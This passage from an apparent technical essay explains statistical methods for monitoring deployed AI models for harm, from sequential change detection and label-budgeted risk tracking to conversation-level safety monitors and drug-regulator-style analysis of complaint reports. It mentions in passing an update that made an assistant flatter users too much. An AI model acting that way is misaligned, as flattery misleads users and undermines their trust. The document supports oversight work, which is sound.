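A developer can restart the evidence and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, do this by dividing one dollar among all future start dates. Suppose the gambler who starts in week $k$ receives $1/(k(k+1))$ of it, so that the shares add up to one. If the bad update comes after a year, that week's gambler has so little money that the alarm takes about 14 weeks, against four for the ordinary CUSUM. After ten years it would take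 about 20. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend the strict limit when a false alarm would be unacceptable, and controlling the average run length when an occasional one is tolerable. Controlling the average run length seems to suit an assistant that is updated often and where an alarm starts an investigation.

### Tracking the error rate of a deployed model

The formulas so far assume that reports follow a Poisson distribution with a known average, which few measurements of a deployed model do. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) started the current line of work by dropping those assumptions in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They define risk as the model's average loss, such as its share of wrong answers, and assume only that the loss on a single case has an upper limit and that the cases are independent.

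Their procedure has three steps:

1. Before release, measure the error rate on cases with known answers, and compute an upper bound $U$ on the true rate.
2. After release, update a lower bound $L_t$ on the average live error rate whenever a new true answer arrives. The bound has to hold at all times at once, which the betting argument makes possible.
3. Raise an alarm when $L_t > U + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a rise too small to matter.

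The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is there because most changes in what users send to a model don't harm its performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the digits in several ways. Blur and scribbled lines did little consistent damage to its accuracy. Only moving the digits off centre, which a person would barely notice, reliably triggered the alarm. A monitor that reacted to any visible change in the images would have raised several unnecessary alarms.

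The procedure can't resolve very small rates. In one of the paper's simulations, with 1,000 cases whose answers were known, $U$ was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate, and $\varepsilon$ was set at 5 points. That may be precise enough for a classifier that is wrong one time in ten, but it is far too coarse for a harm that occurs in one conversation in 300,000.

Tracking the average error since release is also slow to reveal a change that comes late. Suppose a model has handled 10,000 cases with a 5% error rate when an update doubles the rate to 10%, and the team tolerates a rise of 2 percentage points. The average since release doesn't pass 7% until about 6,700 more cases have gone by, so even a perfect measurement of it would give no alarm before then. CUSUM solves the same problem by restarting. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe the remedy of starting a separate test at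 every time point and acting on the first alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a related method that detects larger rises in average loss sooner.

### Betting on ranks

Another method avoids assumptions about the data by using only ranks. It scores each case by how far the model's prediction was from the truth, then calculates the fraction of all scores so far that are at least as large as the newest one. If nothing has changed, the newest score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so this fraction is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gambler can bet that the fraction will be small, which happens when the latest errors are unusually large. The gambler's wealth is a conformal martingale, and Ville's inequality applies to it.

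*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to deployed models. A bet on small fractions multiplies the wealth by $1.5 - p$ when the fraction is $p$, so a case in the top 2% of errors raises it by 48%. An ordinary conformal martingale also reacts to harmless changes. In a test on US data about medical spending, the researchers changed the mix of people after the 500th case in a way that made the model's prediction intervals more reliable, and the ordinary version still raised an alarm. WATCH avoided that alarm by estimating how the mix of inputs had shifted and reweighting the old scores to match. It also runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the likely cause is a change in how outcomes depend on the inputs, which is usually more serious than a change in the inputs themselves.

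Prinster and colleagues then created harmful changes in three datasets and compared WATCH with the older method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, over 200 runs each. In the medical spending data, with a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, WATCH needed about 115 cases to detect the change and the older method needed between 475 and 537. Most of this advantage disappeared when both methods restarted their evidence and aimed for an average of 20,000 cases before a false alarm. WATCH then needed 102 cases and the older method 111. The two were level in a dataset on bicycle hire, and WATCH was about a quarter faster in one on superconductors.

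Bhattacharyya and Ramdas found that restarting has an even larger effect. They proved that when a conformal martingale runs from the first case, its delay in detecting a change can be proportional to the time before the change, while the delay of their restarted version grows only with the logarithm of that time. In a simulation with a clear jump in the average, the restarted version detected late changes up to about 350 times faster. This matters for any product that works well for a long time before it goes wrong.

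The mathematics is still being revised. The first four versions of the WATCH paper stated a central theorem without a condition it needs, which its authors corrected in 2026 with a three-case counterexample. The paper's experiments meet this condition, so the correction does not affect their results.

### When only a few cases have a verdict

All these methods need a label for each case they use, such as the true diagnosis, the right answer, or a reviewer's judgement of whether the advice was dangerous. For a chatbot, a person often has to supply the label. A team that can review only one conversation in a thousand needs to learn as much as possible from each one, and two papers from 2026 suggest different ways to do so.

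Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let an AI judge grade the cases that nobody reviews. They then correct the judge's error with the cases that people have reviewed:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's rate on unreviewed cases} + (\text{true rate} - \text{judge's rate on reviewed cases}).$$

If the judge finds fault with 8% of the unreviewed answers, and on the reviewed ones it finds fault with 9% where people find 12%, the estimate is 11%. The false-alarm limit holds however bad the judge is. A poor judge only makes the alarm slower. (A judge whose standards drift is more dangerous in systems that lack fresh human labels.)

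To test this, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model that answered exam-style questions, with one true label and 15 unlabelled answers at each time step. At step 200 they began to feed it questions that it couldn't answer. Its average error since the start passed the permitted level at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method that uses true labels alone did so at about step 530. Using a better judge, GPT-4.1, brought the new method's alarm forward to about step 450. These gains are modest. The default setting in the experiments allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a team that wanted a stricter limit would have to wait longer for an alarm.

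Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, asks which cases are worth reviewing. If a team reviews every hundredth case and the model goes wrong just after a review, 99 cases pass before anyone could see a sign of it. Cao proves that cleverer scheduling can't remove this wait as long as the schedule depends only on past verdicts. If a share $b$ of cases gets a review, the worst-case delay is at least roughly

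$$\frac{\ln A}{h} + \frac{1}{b},$$

where $A$ sets how rare false alarms must be and $h$ is the average evidence per reviewed case. The proof requires a limit on early false alarms. With only a limit on the average run length, a rule could beat the bound by raising an alarm immediately most of the time, much like the 90% rule above.

A team can watch the inputs for free, however, and start intensive reviewing when they look unusual. Cao tested this on models that predict income and travel time from US census data. The models were trained on data from California, and the monitor was then given data on people from other states. The best schedule based on past verdicts took between 3.4 and 19.5 times as long to raise an alarm as the schedule based on inputs, and the gap widened as the budget shrank.

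Watching inputs has two drawbacks. It misses a change that leaves the inputs alone, as a model update may well do. In 500 travel-time runs where errors rose without any shift in the inputs, and with a budget of one review in 500, this method never raised an alarm within 200,000 cases. A hybrid that also samples on the basis of past verdicts failed to raise one in 49 of the runs. Watching inputs also uses up reviews on harmless shifts. When the income monitor moved from California to Washington, DC, the model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9%, yet the unusual inputs led the system to request more than 99% of the labels. A company with a fixed number of reviewers would have run out of them even though the model was making fewer errors.

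### Stopping a single conversation

Developers can run similar tests on a single conversation instead of the whole product, to interrupt a harmful answer or a failing agent before it finishes. Sadhuka and colleagues convert a checking model's scores for each step of an agent's work into an estimated likelihood ratio between runs that fail and runs that succeed. Across six datasets, this method caught more failures than simpler rules and stopped them earlier. On one dataset, halting doubtful runs kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the computation.

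Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, reached a less favourable conclusion about the likelihood-ratio method. They instead raise an alarm the first time the checker's safety score falls below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold using past conversations with known outcomes, so that no more than a chosen share of the safe ones would have triggered an alarm. On mathematics problems and on attempts to provoke harmful answers, this caught roughly as many failures as the likelihood-ratio method and caught them earlier, about halfway through a wrong solution. In a few settings, one version of the likelihood-ratio method also exceeded its false-alarm limit, probably because it has to estimate the ratio, while Ville's inequality assumes that the bets are fair.

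The two results are easier to reconcile because e-processes are designed to control the false-alarm rate of a test that may run forever. They are less useful for monitoring a conversation, which ends, because a developer can use thousands of finished conversations to calibrate a threshold for the whole length. They are more useful for monitoring a product with no planned last look.

A monitor for single conversations doesn't replace one for the product as a whole. A conversation monitor that wrongly flags 5% of safe conversations will flag about 500,000 of the assistant's 10 million conversations every week. No team could read them all, but a CUSUM can track the weekly number of flags.

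### A harm label and a credible baseline

A better statistic can't make up for a bad label. Schirmer and colleagues compared a purpose-built checker of mathematical reasoning with a free substitute, the language model's own confidence in its words. When they allowed 30% false alarms, the checker caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions and the substitute caught about half. A general safety classifier also missed more than a fifth of the successful attacks in their data on harmful conversations. They conclude that a monitor "is only as good as its signal". OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic update failed for the same reason, because it measured what users liked. If a harm happens after the conversation ends, the developer's logs may contain no label for it at all. A label that arrives months late causes other problems.

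The baseline is just as important. The CUSUM for the assistant assumes an average of two reports a week, and its score drifts upwards if the true average is above 2.9. If the average had been three all along, the score would rise by 0.08 a week and raise alarms even though nothing had changed. A team that counted 20 reports in its first ten weeks would estimate the average at two, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 3.1, so the team couldn't rule out a baseline high enough to make the test worthless. After a year with 104 reports, the interval narrows to between 1.6 and 2.4, but few assistants go a year without an update, a change in their users or a new reporting form, any of which could shift the baseline.

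Methods based on ranks or confidence bounds need less knowledge of the baseline, but they still need a period the team is willing to call normal. Podkopaev and Ramdas use cases from before release, WATCH uses a calibration set, and Zhang and colleagues assume conditions in which the model performs well. Their experiments, like Cao's, used datasets where the researchers introduced the change themselves and knew what normal was. A developer may not know what normal is. For example, OpenAI's natural baseline for the April 2025 update was a version that already flattered users too much.

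## Searching complaints the way drug regulators do

A complaint can describe what happened to the user after the conversation ended, which a developer's logs usually don't show. Drug regulators have searched such reports for decades, and several groups now want a similar system for AI. It would pool reports from anyone who suspects that an AI system hurt somebody, and search them for pairs of product and harm that appear together more often than expected.

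The drug systems grew out of disasters. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) traces the American one to Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that was sold without safety testing and killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress made manufacturers provide evidence of safety before selling a drug, and in 1962 it required them to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Testing before sale wasn't enough, because trials rarely have more than 3,000 participants. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 participants has a particular reaction, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

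Manufacturers must now report to the FDA's database, FAERS, and doctors and patients can choose to. FAERS received about 7.8 million reports between July 2020 and the end of 2024 (Zhong, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Pharmacovigilance study on old drugs repurposed for rare diseases across different indications*). Nobody can read them all, so regulators use statistics to decide which to read first. They look for *disproportionality*, where a harm makes up a larger share of the reports on one product than of the reports on others.

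Someone has to read the reports behind a high ratio before it counts as a *safety signal*, the specialists' term for a possible link between a product and a harm that deserves investigation. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, add that the ratios measure how often people report a harm, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

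The method is attractive because it doesn't require knowing how much people use an assistant. If the number of users doubles, reports of self-harm and reports of wrong answers should both double, so each should remain the same share of all reports.

### The case for a similar system for AI

In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) argue for monitoring medical AI the way regulators monitor drugs. They object that developers mostly monitor error rates and so miss what happens when doctors and patients use the software. They propose letting anyone in contact with an AI system report a problem. The report would give the version, the hardware, the events leading up to the error and any other systems that affected the result. They call this "algorithmovigilance", a term from a 2021 article by Embi that has caught on in health care. *Compliance-by-Design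 in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* describes the term as established and recommends setting alert thresholds before deployment.

Gailmard and colleagues extend the idea to general-purpose models. They would require developers to report a narrow class of severe events, invite everyone else to report voluntarily, and give some legal protection to those who report promptly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls such a system "a critical first step" toward using data to judge regulation. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary national hub, probably run by NIST.

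There is some evidence that people notice problems that software misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were production incidents, so the figure may be quite different for harm to users.

Existing laws won't produce the collection of reports that this kind of search needs. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports only of grave events, such as deaths or a dangerous loss of control. Gailmard and colleagues also want mandatory reporting to start narrow, so that trivial reports don't overwhelm the agencies. That makes sense if an official will read each report, but disproportionality analysis needs many ordinary complaints for comparison. Those would have to come from voluntary reports or from the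 developers' own support desks.

### Four measures and their thresholds

Suppose a developer has 400 reports about a new version of its assistant, and 12 of them concern self-harm. It also has 4,000 reports about other versions, and 30 of those concern self-harm.

| | Self-harm | Other harms and complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | $a = 12$ | $b = 388$ | 400 |
| Other versions | $c = 30$ | $d = 3{,}970$ | 4,000 |

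The *proportional reporting ratio* divides one share by the other:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{3\%}{0.75\%} = 4.0.$$

The *reporting odds ratio* compares odds instead of shares:

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{ad}{bc} = \frac{12 \times 3{,}970}{388 \times 30} = 4.1.$$

Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.1 to 8.1, calculated by adding and subtracting $1.96\sqrt{1/a+1/b+1/c+1/d}$ on the logarithmic scale. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the two small counts, 12 and 30, so collecting thousands more complaints about other things would hardly narrow the interval.

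The other two measures start from the number of reports to expect if version and harm were unrelated. Self-harm accounts for 42 of all 4,400 reports, so among 400 reports the expected number is $E = 400 \times 42/4{,}400 = 3.8$. The *information component* is the base-2 logarithm of observed over expected, which makes it 0 when the two are equal and 1 when the observed number is double. A common version adds half a report to each side:

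$$\text{IC} = \log_2\frac{a+0.5}{E+0.5} = \log_2\frac{12.5}{4.3} \approx 1.5.$$

Adding the halves is a simple form of shrinkage, which pulls an estimate towards "nothing unusual" when there is little data. Suling and Pigeot (2012) explain in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* that the first two measures are unstable at small counts and produce many false alarms for very rare events. One report where 0.1 were expected gives a ratio of 10, and so do 100 reports where 10 were expected. With the halves added, the first ratio drops to 2.5 and the second only to 9.6.

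The *empirical Bayes geometric mean*, or EBGM, learns from the database how much to shrink. It treats the count for each pair as a Poisson variable with mean $\lambda E$, where $\lambda$ is the true ratio. It then estimates how $\lambda$ varies across all pairs of product and harm, and uses that distribution as the starting assumption about each one. If the distribution is a gamma distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the updated average for one pair is

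$$\frac{a+\alpha}{E+\beta},$$

so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ work like the added halves. The full method mixes two gamma distributions and reports the geometric mean of $\lambda$.

Cutroneo and colleagues list the usual thresholds.

| Measure | Usual threshold for an alarm | New version |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with chi-square at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 4.0, chi-square 17: alarm |
| ROR | Lower 95% limit above 1 and at least 3 reports | Lower limit 2.1: alarm |
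| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0 | Lower limit about 0.6: alarm |
| EBGM | Lower limit of the 90% interval at least 2 | Probably below 2: no alarm |

The last row depends on the rest of the database, but even without shrinkage the lower limit would be only about 1.8. So the choice of measure can determine whether anyone investigates. Suling and Pigeot acknowledge that shrinkage can hide a real problem. Ou, Cui and colleagues (2024) note in *Analysis of tirzepatide in the US FDA adverse event reporting system (FAERS)* that the two Bayesian measures, IC and EBGM, tend to flag problems later.

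Some researchers try to be cautious by requiring all four measures to agree. That still left Ou and colleagues with 100 kinds of event for the weight-loss drug tirzepatide, and Zhong and colleagues with 145 for the epilepsy drug fenfluramine. Agreement is weak confirmation because all four measures use the same four counts. In both papers, the printed formula for EBGM is $a/E$, with no shrinkage.

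A developer would have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. With 20 versions and 200 categories of harm, it would have 4,000 tables to check. Even if nothing were wrong, a rule with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm per table would produce about 100 false alarms. Rechecking the tables every week would add more, unless the developer used a sequential test.

### How publicity could produce the same table

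Suppose the new version is no more harmful than the old ones. While it is in use, 50 people harm themselves after talking to it, and 6% of such cases normally lead to a report. That makes 3 reports of self-harm and 388 about other things, so self-harm accounts for 0.77% of reports, almost the same share as for the older versions.

Suppose a newspaper runs a story about chatbots and suicide in the week of the release, and 24% of those affected contact the developer, instead of 6%. The developer receives 12 reports of self-harm and 388 other reports. These counts match the table above and trigger the same alarms, although no more people have been harmed.

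Publicity about a drug reaction can lead people to report it more often, which drug researchers call notoriety bias. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug withdrawn because it could destroy muscle tissue. After the withdrawal, reports of the same reaction increased for other statins. They also mention more recent studies that found publicity less important for detection than people had feared. Still, chatbots get a lot of press, and a new version tends to get it at launch. A developer can check whether publicity caused a rise in self-harm reports by looking at when they arrived. If it did, self-harm should also make up a larger share of reports about older versions still in use at the same time.

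Under-reporting distorts a ratio less than a count, provided it affects all harms and versions equally. If only 6% of people report anything, for example, both shares stay the same. But the ratio can mislead when some harms are easier to recognise than others. Cutroneo and colleagues consider voluntary reports most useful for rare, striking reactions that are usually caused by drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels. They are much less useful for heart attacks, which are common anyway and which few people would blame on a pill. By analogy, pooled chatbot complaints would be better at revealing dangerous dosage advice than a gradual increase in loneliness.

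Duplicate reports alone can trigger an alarm. A user, a parent and a lawyer may all report the same event. If six of the 12 self-harm reports were duplicates, the odds ratio would fall to 2.0 and its lower limit to 0.8, below the threshold. Cutroneo and colleagues say that no method of removing duplicates is clearly best and that some duplicates are likely to remain, so they recommend also reviewing the individual cases.

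A flood of reports about one version can also hide a real problem with another, an effect called masking. Suppose that one older version had caused a scandal and brought in another 300 reports of self-harm. The comparison group would then have 330 self-harm reports among 4,300, or 7.7%, and the new version's ratio would fall from 4.0 to 0.4. The remedy is to repeat the analysis without the version that caused the scandal.

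The ratio also depends on complaints that have nothing to do with the harm. If the new version fixed a bug that had annoyed thousands of people, it might receive 3 reports of self-harm among only 100 complaints, and the ratio would again be 4.0. A low ratio is no evidence that a product is safe. If a version made every kind of harm four times as common, all the shares would stay the same and the ratio would be 1.0.

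### How well the measures find known drug effects

Researchers test these measures on reference sets, which mix pairs of a drug and an effect known to be real with pairs believed to be false. The usual score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen real pair ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Two of the measures scored low when *Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm* tested them on FAERS reports from 2004 to 2009. On 158 pairs from OMOP, a widely used reference set, the information component scored 0.62 and EBGM scored 0.60. On 1,148 pairs from a database of side effects, they scored 0.67 and 0.66.

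The OMOP set may be a particularly hard test because voluntary reports work worst for harms that are common even in people who take no drug. According to *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, two of the set's four outcomes, heart attacks and bleeding in the upper gut, are of this kind.

*Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* reports better results for disproportionality, which found between 60% and 87% of the known reactions in the paper's tests, and more of them when there were more reports. Between 93% and 100% of its alarms were correct, but that figure depends on what share of the tested pairs were real effects. If a measure catches 60% of real effects and wrongly flags 10% of false pairs, 86% of its alarms will be correct when half of all pairs are real, but only 6% when one in 100 is.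 A company searching thousands of combinations for something new is much closer to the second case.

No measure is clearly the best. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes a comparison of measures across the databases of regulators, international bodies and drug companies. Performance depended heavily on the database and the threshold, and measures that caught more real effects often raised more false alarms. The share of correct alarms fell as a drug got older.

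The evidence on speed is weaker. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* says that disproportionality methods can detect problems years earlier than manual review. But Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*, point out that the reference sets used in many tests don't record when regulators first confirmed each effect. If a test includes reports from after that date, it partly measures how well the method confirms effects that were already known. To make fairer tests possible, they assembled 110,823 pairs of drug and side effect from European product information, each with the date it was added.

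Reading individual cases can also reveal harm quickly. Gailmard and colleagues describe RADAR, a project in which academics have investigated suspicious drug reactions since 1998. It identified some reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants sooner than the FDA did alone. This suggests that developers should read every serious complaint when there are only a few dozen, and use ratios when there are too many to read.

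### What would change with AI

Reports about a drug can accumulate for decades because its active ingredient stays the same, but an AI model may change every month. Balendran and colleagues list ease of updating as one of the main differences between AI and drugs. Users often don't know which version they used, so the developer would need to attach the version number to each report automatically and decide whether a new system prompt or safety filter counts as a new product.

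Frequent releases leave each version with few reports. In the example, a version with 400 reports in a month needs at least seven about self-harm to push the lower limit of the odds ratio above 1. If the version doubles the expected number from three to six, the chance of reaching seven is 39%. With weekly releases and 100 reports each, three self-harm reports would be enough, but the chance of catching a doubling falls to 19%. Pooling four weekly versions lowers the chance to about 9% if only one of them causes a doubling.

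Someone also has to decide which reports count as self-harm. Drug regulators sort reports with MedDRA, a shared medical dictionary with a hierarchy of terms. AI has several competing schemes for classifying incidents. Sidhu and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database hosts several of them but has never applied any of them to all its records, and that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. They also ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. A long, damaging relationship with a chatbot could be counted either way, and the choice would change the numbers in the table.

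A developer could use a language model to sort its complaints. Kefala and colleagues used one to match side effects to MedDRA terms, though they warn that a successful match may still be imprecise. As with any classifier, changing the sorter can make harm appear to rise or fall. The complaints are stored as text, so the developer can avoid this by running the same sorter over all of them.

Most reports would come from ordinary users, but this is less of a problem than it may seem. Consumers sent in 94% of the reports on tirzepatide and 61% of those on fenfluramine. When Zhong and colleagues repeated their fenfluramine analysis with only the reports from health professionals, eight of the 11 new possible side effects they had highlighted still stood out.

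Choosing the comparison reports is harder. If the new version first goes into a companionship app, it may attract more reports of self-harm because the app's users are lonelier. Drug researchers call this confounding by indication. For example, seizures were among the 145 events flagged for fenfluramine, which people take for severe epilepsy.

Comparing companionship apps only with each other would reduce this bias, but it would also hide any harm they all cause. Cutroneo and colleagues describe how heart damage from one cancer drug can go unnoticed when the drug is compared with other cancer drugs, because many of them damage the heart too. They recommend starting with the full database and using narrower comparisons as a check. Even the full database wouldn't help if every version had the same fault, as when successive OpenAI models flattered users.

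Unlike drug regulators, developers know how much their product is used, so they can calculate reports per million conversations and catch a version that makes everything worse. The ratios are more useful to outsiders, such as a regulator that has a public pool of reports but no usage figures.

Developers also have the advantage of being able to repeat what happened. To find out whether a drug caused a reaction, a doctor may stop it, or occasionally give it again, and see how the patient responds. Balendran and colleagues suggest that the equivalent for AI is reproducing the error. In the example, the developer could replay the 12 conversations 100 times each on the new and old versions and compare how often each version gives a dangerous reply. If the conversations still exist, this would show within a day whether the complaints came from a worse model or a burst of publicity. It wouldn't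 prove that the reply caused the self-harm, and it works less well for long conversations, because what the user wrote later depended on what the model had already said.

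## Testing which groups report harm too often

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu, Raji and Recht compare reports from different groups of people who use the same product, whereas drug regulators compare complaints about different products. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot, or is refused a loan by a bank's software, can't tell whether it was bad luck or part of a pattern. There may be a pattern if a group's share of the reports is much larger than its share of users, and a sequential test can flag this as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test requires each group's share of users, but not the total number of users.

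### From a share of reports to a relative risk

Suppose people under 18 make up 10% of an assistant's users. Call a group's share of users $\mu_G^0$ and its share of reports $\mu_G$. For a chosen factor $\beta$, the test decides between

$$H_0: \mu_G \le \beta\mu_G^0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1: \mu_G > \beta\mu_G^0.$$

With $\beta = 1.75$, an alarm means there is strong evidence that under-18s send more than 17.5% of the reports.

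They could be sending more because they suffer more harm or because they complain more readily. To separate the two, the paper defines the *report-to-incidence ratio*, $\rho = P(\text{report})/P(\text{harm})$, which is the number of reports, true or false, per harmful event. For one group it is $\rho_G$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{\mu_G}{\mu_G^0} = \frac{P(\text{report}\mid G)}{P(\text{report})} = RR_G \times \frac{\rho_G}{\rho},$$

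where $RR_G$ is the group's relative risk, here its rate of harm divided by the average for all users. If the group reports at most $b$ times as readily as average, and its share of reports is at least $\beta$ times its share of users, then

$$RR_G \ge \beta/b.$$

In the paper's example, $\beta = 1.75$ and $b = 1.25$, so the relative risk is at least $1.75/1.25 = 1.4$, meaning the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than average. But if under-18s might report twice as readily as other users, the bound falls to $1.75/2 = 0.875$, and the same alarm could come from a group that suffers harm slightly less often than average.

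A developer can't estimate $b$ from the reports alone. It could survey a random sample of users about whether they had been harmed and whether they had reported it, but for a harm that occurs once in 300,000 conversations, the survey would find almost nobody who had experienced it. The developer would have to measure $b$ on a more common harm and assume that people report both in the same way.

The paper also derives a lower bound on the group's absolute rate of harm. Let $t$ be the reporting rate of harmed members of the group and $f$ that of unharmed members, both divided by the average reporting rate of all users. The rate of harm is then at least $(\beta - f)/(t - f)$. With $\beta = 1.5$, $t = 2$ and $f = 1$, at least half the group must have suffered harm. When harm is rare, $t$ can be much larger. In the example of the assistant with two reports a week, 6% of harmed people report, against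 an average of two reports per 10 million conversations, so $t$ is 300,000. If nobody reports falsely, the bound is one in 200,000, which is 1.5 times the average rate of harm.

### A separate bet on each group

The test gives each group its own e-process, in which a gambler with one dollar bets on every report that it will come from that group. The logarithm of the gambler's wealth changes by

$$\ln\!\left(1 + \lambda_t(\mathbf{1}_t - \beta\mu_G^0)\right),$$

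where $\mathbf{1}_t$ is 1 if report $t$ comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda_t$, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. An algorithm sets $\lambda_t$ from the earlier reports, so the bets grow when the group keeps turning up.

With $\beta = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, each report from an under-18 multiplies the wealth by 1.85 and every other report multiplies it by 0.85. If under-18s send exactly 15% of reports, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair.

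With 20 groups there are 20 gamblers, any of whom could get lucky. The paper therefore divides the permitted chance of a false alarm, $\alpha$, equally among the groups (a Bonferroni correction). Each gambler must reach $|\mathcal{G}|/\alpha$ dollars, where $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of groups. With $\alpha = 10\%$, the threshold is 10 dollars for one group and 200 dollars for 20.

If under-18s really send 30% of the reports, the best bet reaches 10 dollars after about 33 reports and 200 dollars after about 75. Going from 20 groups to 200 would add only about 33 more reports, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the number of groups. In the paper's vaccine data, correcting for the number of groups changed the time of the first alarm relatively little.

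The size of the group matters much more. A group with 1% of users and 3% of reports is as over-represented as the under-18s, but the test would need about 900 reports to flag it, again with 20 groups. At two reports a week, 75 reports take almost nine months and 900 take more than eight years, so a developer would have to run this test on a more common complaint than hospitalization.

Like the drug regulators' ratios, the test misses a rise that leaves all the shares unchanged, such as one caused by an update that hurts every group equally. But the groups don't have to be demographic. The paper suggests grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received, to find a badly made batch, and a developer could likewise group users by model version. If the bad update went to a random half of the assistant's users and doubled their reports from one a week to two, while the other half still sent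 one, two-thirds of reports would come from the half with the update. With $\beta = 1$, a single group and a 5% limit on false alarms, the alarm would take about 53 reports, or 18 weeks. The CUSUM needed about four weeks after a full release, but it relied on a known baseline. Comparing two halves at the same time requires no baseline, and a newspaper story that made everybody more likely to report wouldn't trigger the alarm.

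### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

The researchers tried their test on VAERS, the US system for reporting suspected vaccine side effects. COVID-19 vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men. The researchers took the reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, in the order VAERS received them, and tested 29 groups defined by sex and age, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 2$.

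The betting test flagged men aged 18–29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12–17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Raising $\beta$ to 3 delayed the alarm for the men by only 13 days, to 5 April, so they were heavily over-represented in the reports.

For comparison, the researchers ran a simpler test that counts a group's reports and raises an alarm when the count exceeds the permitted share by a safety margin. With a margin wide enough to guarantee that the false-alarm rate stays within its limit, the test flagged the men after 69 reports. With a narrower margin, which is reliable only once there are many reports, it flagged them after 34, on 22 February.

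Doctors had begun to describe individual cases in early 2021, and later studies confirmed that young men were the most affected. The paper suggests that the test could have found this with less data than those studies used. That seems plausible, but the researchers picked myocarditis because others had already found the problem. If a team had tested 1,000 kinds of side effect in the same 29 groups, the threshold would have risen from 290 dollars to 290,000, or from 5.7 to 12.6 on the logarithmic scale. If the number of reports needed grew in proportion to that logarithm, the alarm would have come after about 135 reports instead of 61. The data reached 111 reports by 20 April and 241 by 8 May, so the alarm would have come in late April or early May. This would still have been useful, but it is a month or more later than the published date.

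The group shares were also approximate. The government's vaccination data gave totals by age and by sex but not for combinations of the two, so the researchers multiplied the share of vaccinated people aged 18–29 by the share who were male. This is correct only if the proportion of men is the same at every age. If the calculation gives 7% for a group that is really 8% of the vaccinated, a test that sets $\beta$ to 2 is effectively using 1.75.

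The shares also changed over time. Children aged 12–15 became eligible only on 10 May, so a fixed share for the 12–17 group would be too high for March and would delay an alarm for that group. For a group that gets the vaccine early, a fixed share would be too low at first. If the group makes up 5% of everyone who is eventually vaccinated but 15% of those vaccinated in the first two months, it could easily send 15% of the early reports and trigger a false alarm at $\beta = 2$. According to the paper, the test can be adapted to changing shares. A developer could recalculate them every week from its own logs, at least for groups it can identify.

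The test also doesn't adjust for how much myocarditis each group would have had without the vaccine, so a group more prone to the illness could trigger an alarm even if the vaccine is harmless.

### Refused mortgages

The paper's other experiment used US mortgage applications from 2019. The news outlet The Markup had already shown that racial disparities in approvals remained after accounting for applicants' finances. The researchers counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy level of debt relative to income. They tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age, using about 183,000 applications that three large lenders had refused.

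Nobody had collected complaints about these decisions, so the researchers simulated them in three ways:

- **Reporting tracks harm.** Refused applicants with healthy finances report 90% of the time, and those in worse positions 50%, 30% or 10% of the time.
- **Everyone reports.** Every refused applicant complains.
- **Reporting runs against harm.** Applicants with healthy finances report only 10% of the time, and those in the worst position 90%.

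The table shows the average number of reports before the betting test raised its first alarm, over 100 random orderings of the data. The true relative risk of the flagged group is in brackets.

| $\beta$ | Reporting tracks harm | Everyone reports | Reporting runs against harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
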